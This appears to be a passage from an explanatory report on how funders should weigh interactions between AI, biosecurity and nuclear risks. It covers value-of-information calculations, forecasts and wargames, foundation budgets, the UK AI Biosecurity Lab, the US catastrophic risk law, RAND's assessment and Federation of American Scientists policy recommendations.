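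The Federation of American Scientists includes restrictions on advanced AI chips among its policy options because they can limit how capable AI models become and how far the models spread. The restrictions could also convince a rival government that it is in a race it has to win. An analyst who counts only one of these effects will misjudge the policy.

Sometimes funders don't even know the sign of an interaction, as with war's effect on the risk from AI. If an indirect effect is equally likely to be +0.8 or −0.6, its average is +0.1, well short of 0.4. A pilot project would then be a sensible start if the funder could stop it before it did much harm.

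### Ignore, discount or investigate

Leaving an interaction out of the sum is the same as estimating it at zero. This is reasonable when no plausible value reaches the break-even point, or when all the candidate projects have similar indirect effects, as two vaccine grants might. It is a mistake as a general policy because it undervalues projects, such as diplomacy, whose benefits are mostly indirect.

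A cautious estimate is better when the effect is probably real and the decision can't wait for a study. One method is to average the estimate for this project with the usual size of such effects, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose effects of this kind average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and B's supporters estimate 0.8, with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on their estimate is

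0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2

and the cautious figure is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.24, which is too low for B to win. If the supporters' standard error were 0.2, the weight would be 0.5 and the figure 0.45, just enough. Uncertain harms need the same treatment. A funder who discounts uncertain benefits but takes uncertain harms at face value will be biased against any project with many links to other risks.

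Paying to learn more makes sense when the answer could change the choice and would arrive in time. Suppose there is a 25% chance that x is 1.2 and a 75% chance that it is zero. On average B removes 0.9 units per dollar, so without more information the funder should choose A. A study that settled the question would let the funder switch to B when x is 1.2 and B is worth 1.8. The average result would be

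0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.2

The study is therefore worth up to a sixth of the budget, because spending the remaining five-sixths at 1.2 units per dollar would achieve as much as spending the whole budget at 1.0.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, considers research worth funding as long as the best option after it, counting the cost of the research, is more cost-effective than the best option before it. Barrett measures risk reduction per dollar and avoids putting a price on lives, partly because published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. In Barrett's illustration, food stockpiles could help after either an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so better information about either risk could change their value. The basic model treats catastrophes as causally independent. It can include interactions, but Barrett acknowledges that modelling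 many of them explicitly could be difficult.

The value of perfect information is only an upper limit on the value of a real study, since real studies can be wrong. The table extends the same invented example to studies that are right less often.

| How often the study is right | Value of B after a favourable result | Average units removed per dollar | Most the study is worth (share of budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
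| 100% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.29 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because even a favourable result only brings B level with A.

A study is also worth more when it informs a larger budget. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. At 80% accuracy and with these odds, a study at that price would pay for itself if it informed a budget of more than about $21 million. Few funders spend that much on one question, but several can use the same result, so it may make sense for them to share the cost even when none would pay for the study alone.

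A recent grant buys this kind of information. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), University of Virginia researchers will examine how well AI systems' benchmark scores track real laboratory capabilities. In the forecasts of epidemic risk, a high written score implied a larger increase in danger than actual laboratory success did. Under the same assumptions, the study would be worth its cost if it guided at least $37 million of spending.

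### When forecasts and exercises are worth the cost

A conditional forecast, in which experts estimate one risk with and without some other event, costs far less than a laboratory trial. It is most useful when the break-even point lies within the range of answers they might plausibly give. Suppose B is worth funding only if a nuclear war would raise AI risk by at least seven points. If nearly all the experts answer between zero and four, the funder can reject B even though they disagree about the exact effect. If the answers run from one point to thirty, the funder has mainly learned that the question is still open.

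Exercises are better for discovering effects that nobody has listed. The Federation of American Scientists recommends wargames because many of the dangers arise from how people perceive each other and decide under pressure, and tests of an AI model alone can miss these. A wargame seldom yields a probability, but it might reveal an effect to add to the sum, such as an official treating an AI company's security breach as an act of war.

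Carpenter and colleagues recommend studying several categories of risk in parallel and writing scenarios that explain what caused each disaster and what could have limited it. Those details help a funder identify projects that would break a chain of events. Carpenter and colleagues also discuss a RAND exercise in which teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. A language model made little difference to the plans, but they note that the exercise left open whether the same teams might later have found another way to use such models for mass harm.

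Evidence is of little use to a funding decision if it arrives after the money has been spent. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking of any policy whether the relevant evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits become locked in, and whether anyone can speed it up. It also warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials collect indicators that never lead to action. Before commissioning a study, a funder can write down which result would change how it allocates the money. If no result would, the study isn't worth paying for to inform that decision.

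### How philanthropic funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has one leader for its grants on AI safety and biosecurity. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the latest totals, including $352 million committed to AI work in August.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
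| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

AI received about 85% of the combined AI and pandemic funding in 2024 and 84% in 2025, although both budgets roughly doubled. Ord's estimates of the two risks would imply a somewhat lower share for AI, about 75%. But one funder's split is weak evidence of whether the world's spending is balanced, because governments spend far more on disease than any foundation does.

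Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. A mistake by Coefficient Giving about how risks interact could therefore affect a large amount of money.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its growth more than money does, which changes the break-even test. Suppose staff need ten hours to investigate each $1 million of grants like A, but only five for grants like B. If x is zero, A removes more risk per dollar, but B removes 20% more per staff hour. The organisation has also sped up approvals, and a typical grant now needs active agreement from one person besides its main investigator. Fast decisions by specialists suit urgent work, but they leave less time to notice side effects on other risks.

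Nuclear funders work with far smaller sums. Toma (2022) estimated that the MacArthur Foundation's exit from the field would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even allowing for new funders. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes an attempt to attract more donors, with up to $10.2 million in launch support. Carnegie, the largest private funder in the area, awarded more than $160 million through its nuclear security programme between 1983 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation. By contrast, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million in a single grant to a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

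The consortium's first open round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The consortium had planned to explore AI-related threats, but none of the 12 project titles mentions AI. The closest is a $385,000 project on US-China competition and emerging technologies. Another $440,000 funds work on crisis channels between nuclear rivals, which might also help in an AI emergency.

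Philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security between 2014 and 2020, while one rough estimate puts total spending, including governments', at around $4 billion. On those figures, losing every philanthropic dollar would reduce the total by little more than 1%. The small philanthropic share doesn't prove that another dollar would achieve more on nuclear risk than on AI. The case for giving depends on whether foundations pay for things that governments don't, such as unofficial talks between rivals.

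The OpenAI Foundation puts biosecurity and AI model safety in one programme, called AI Resilience, alongside work on how AI affects children. Taylor says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the biosecurity work will cover both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. The foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year, but that also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. Its longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers both curing diseases and AI resilience, so neither figure shows how much will go to catastrophic risk.

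### A joint government laboratory

The British government announced a combined AI and biosecurity programme in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes up to £300 million in backing for the lab, but only a third of that is public money. According to Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, the rest is computing credits, access to AI models and technical support from the two companies. The lab will begin by looking for new biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. It is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

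Credits are worth their face value only if the lab lacks computing. If the main obstacle is laboratory space or trained staff, the £100 million will matter far more than the rest. The government has not set a period for spending it. Spread over two years, it would be £50 million a year, and over ten years, £10 million.

### The US law and RAND's assessment

US law has required a combined assessment since 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate it jointly. They must work with officials from across the government, including the defence, health and energy departments and NASA.

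The report to Congress has to include expert estimates of the cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether the risk will change over the next ten years, and an explanation of what limits the assessment. Interactions between threats aren't on the list of required contents, although a cumulative estimate is hard to make without assuming something about them. The Act also requires plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, including one that disables several levels of critical infrastructure for a long time.

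The first report was due by 23 December 2023. RAND carried out the assessment for the government and publicised it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October. The Act requires a new report only every ten years. That is often enough for supervolcanoes, whose largest eruptions come about once every 15,000 years, but far too rarely for AI. Events made experts' early 2025 forecasts of epidemic risk out of date within months.

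Willis and colleagues explain why they do not focus on probabilities, and they grade the evidence for each hazard. They found published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. For AI they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. They advise governments to write plans where the evidence is adequate, fund coordinated research where it isn't, and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve. This is sound advice, but a funder can't use it to judge whether x is above 0.4. Even a wide range of probabilities would be more useful for that than a grade for the evidence.

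### The Federation's recommendations

The Federation of American Scientists published a broader set of proposals in May 2026, after workshops that drew more than 300 people. The proposals fall into six groups, and the Federation describes government capacity as a foundation and the other five as pillars.

| Recommendation | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Build government capacity | Expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, create a reserve of AI experts, share warnings with other governments |
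| Improve testing and early warning | Measure reliability, dangerous abilities and the automation of AI research, and monitor models after release |
| Govern the technology | Protect model weights, control access to chips and dangerous capabilities, require developers' safety plans |
| Govern how institutions use AI | Demand independent review and real human control for high-risk uses, set up national incident reporting, run wargames |
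| Favour defenders | Give trusted defenders early access to new models, fund AI for cyber defence and DNA screening |
| Build resilience | Strengthen back-up systems, disease surveillance and crisis communication, and rehearse worst cases |

One testing proposal is to develop methods for converting a model's test results into estimates of real-world risk, which would help directly with unknown interactions. Without such methods, a funder who learns that a new model scores twice as high on a biology test won't know whether the risk of an epidemic has risen by 5% or fivefold.

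Willis and colleagues at RAND list no response or recovery measures for an AI disaster, because they consider it too uncertain how one would unfold. The Federation wants governments to rehearse a loss of control anyway, to find out who has the legal authority to act and whom to call. This position seems stronger, because officials can settle those questions without knowing exactly how a disaster would happen.

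The Federation calls basic cybersecurity measures, such as back-ups and recovery plans, "no-regrets investments". They are useful whatever AI turns out to do, so a government can begin before the interactions are known. But a project that helps in every case is not always the best use of limited money. Project B reduces risk by 0.6 units whatever x is, yet a funder with one dollar should still choose A if x is small.

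The Federation regards its pillars as mutually dependent and doesn't want governments to finish one before starting the next. That is reasonable for a national government, but it gives less guidance to a foundation that can pay for only one or two measures. The Federation also acknowledges that its measures can have drawbacks. For example, restricting access to a model can delay beneficial uses, so the Federation recommends clear criteria and dates for reviewing each restriction.

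### Joint programmes and specialist teams

The Federation began its project because experts on AI, biological, cyber and nuclear risk often worked separately, without a common language. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) favour studies that combine several lines of research. A joint programme can find projects that departments that each cover one risk would all reject, and it can stop two departments from claiming the same benefit.

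It may also judge individual projects less well. Assessing a pathogen laboratory takes different knowledge from assessing a missile warning system, and a generalist may miss a flaw that a specialist would spot. Suppose that merging two teams reveals indirect benefits that raise the value of a tenth of the grants by half, but weaker technical judgement lowers the value of all grants by 10%. The result is

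(1 + 0.1 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.945

so the merger loses about 5% of the original value. If the specialists stayed in place and a small central group found the same benefits at a cost of 2% of the budget, the result would be 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, a gain of about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show why a funder might add a coordinating group before merging departments.

Responsibility can also become unclear when a dozen agencies contribute to an assessment, because each can assume that another will act on it. The Federation leaves open whether its proposed AI capacity should sit in the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, Defense, another agency or some combination. Wherever the capacity sits, one named office should remain responsible for responding to each danger. If the British lab detects a new pathogen, for instance, somebody must have the authority to order tests and release supplies.

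Funders can cooperate without merging, as members of the nuclear consortium do. Longview Philanthropy has a fund for nuclear weapons policy, while Founders Pledge's fund covers all kinds of global catastrophic risk. Different combinations of members support each project. Carnegie and Founders Pledge contributed to the crisis-channels grant, so a nuclear specialist and a funder that compares many risks both judged it worth supporting.
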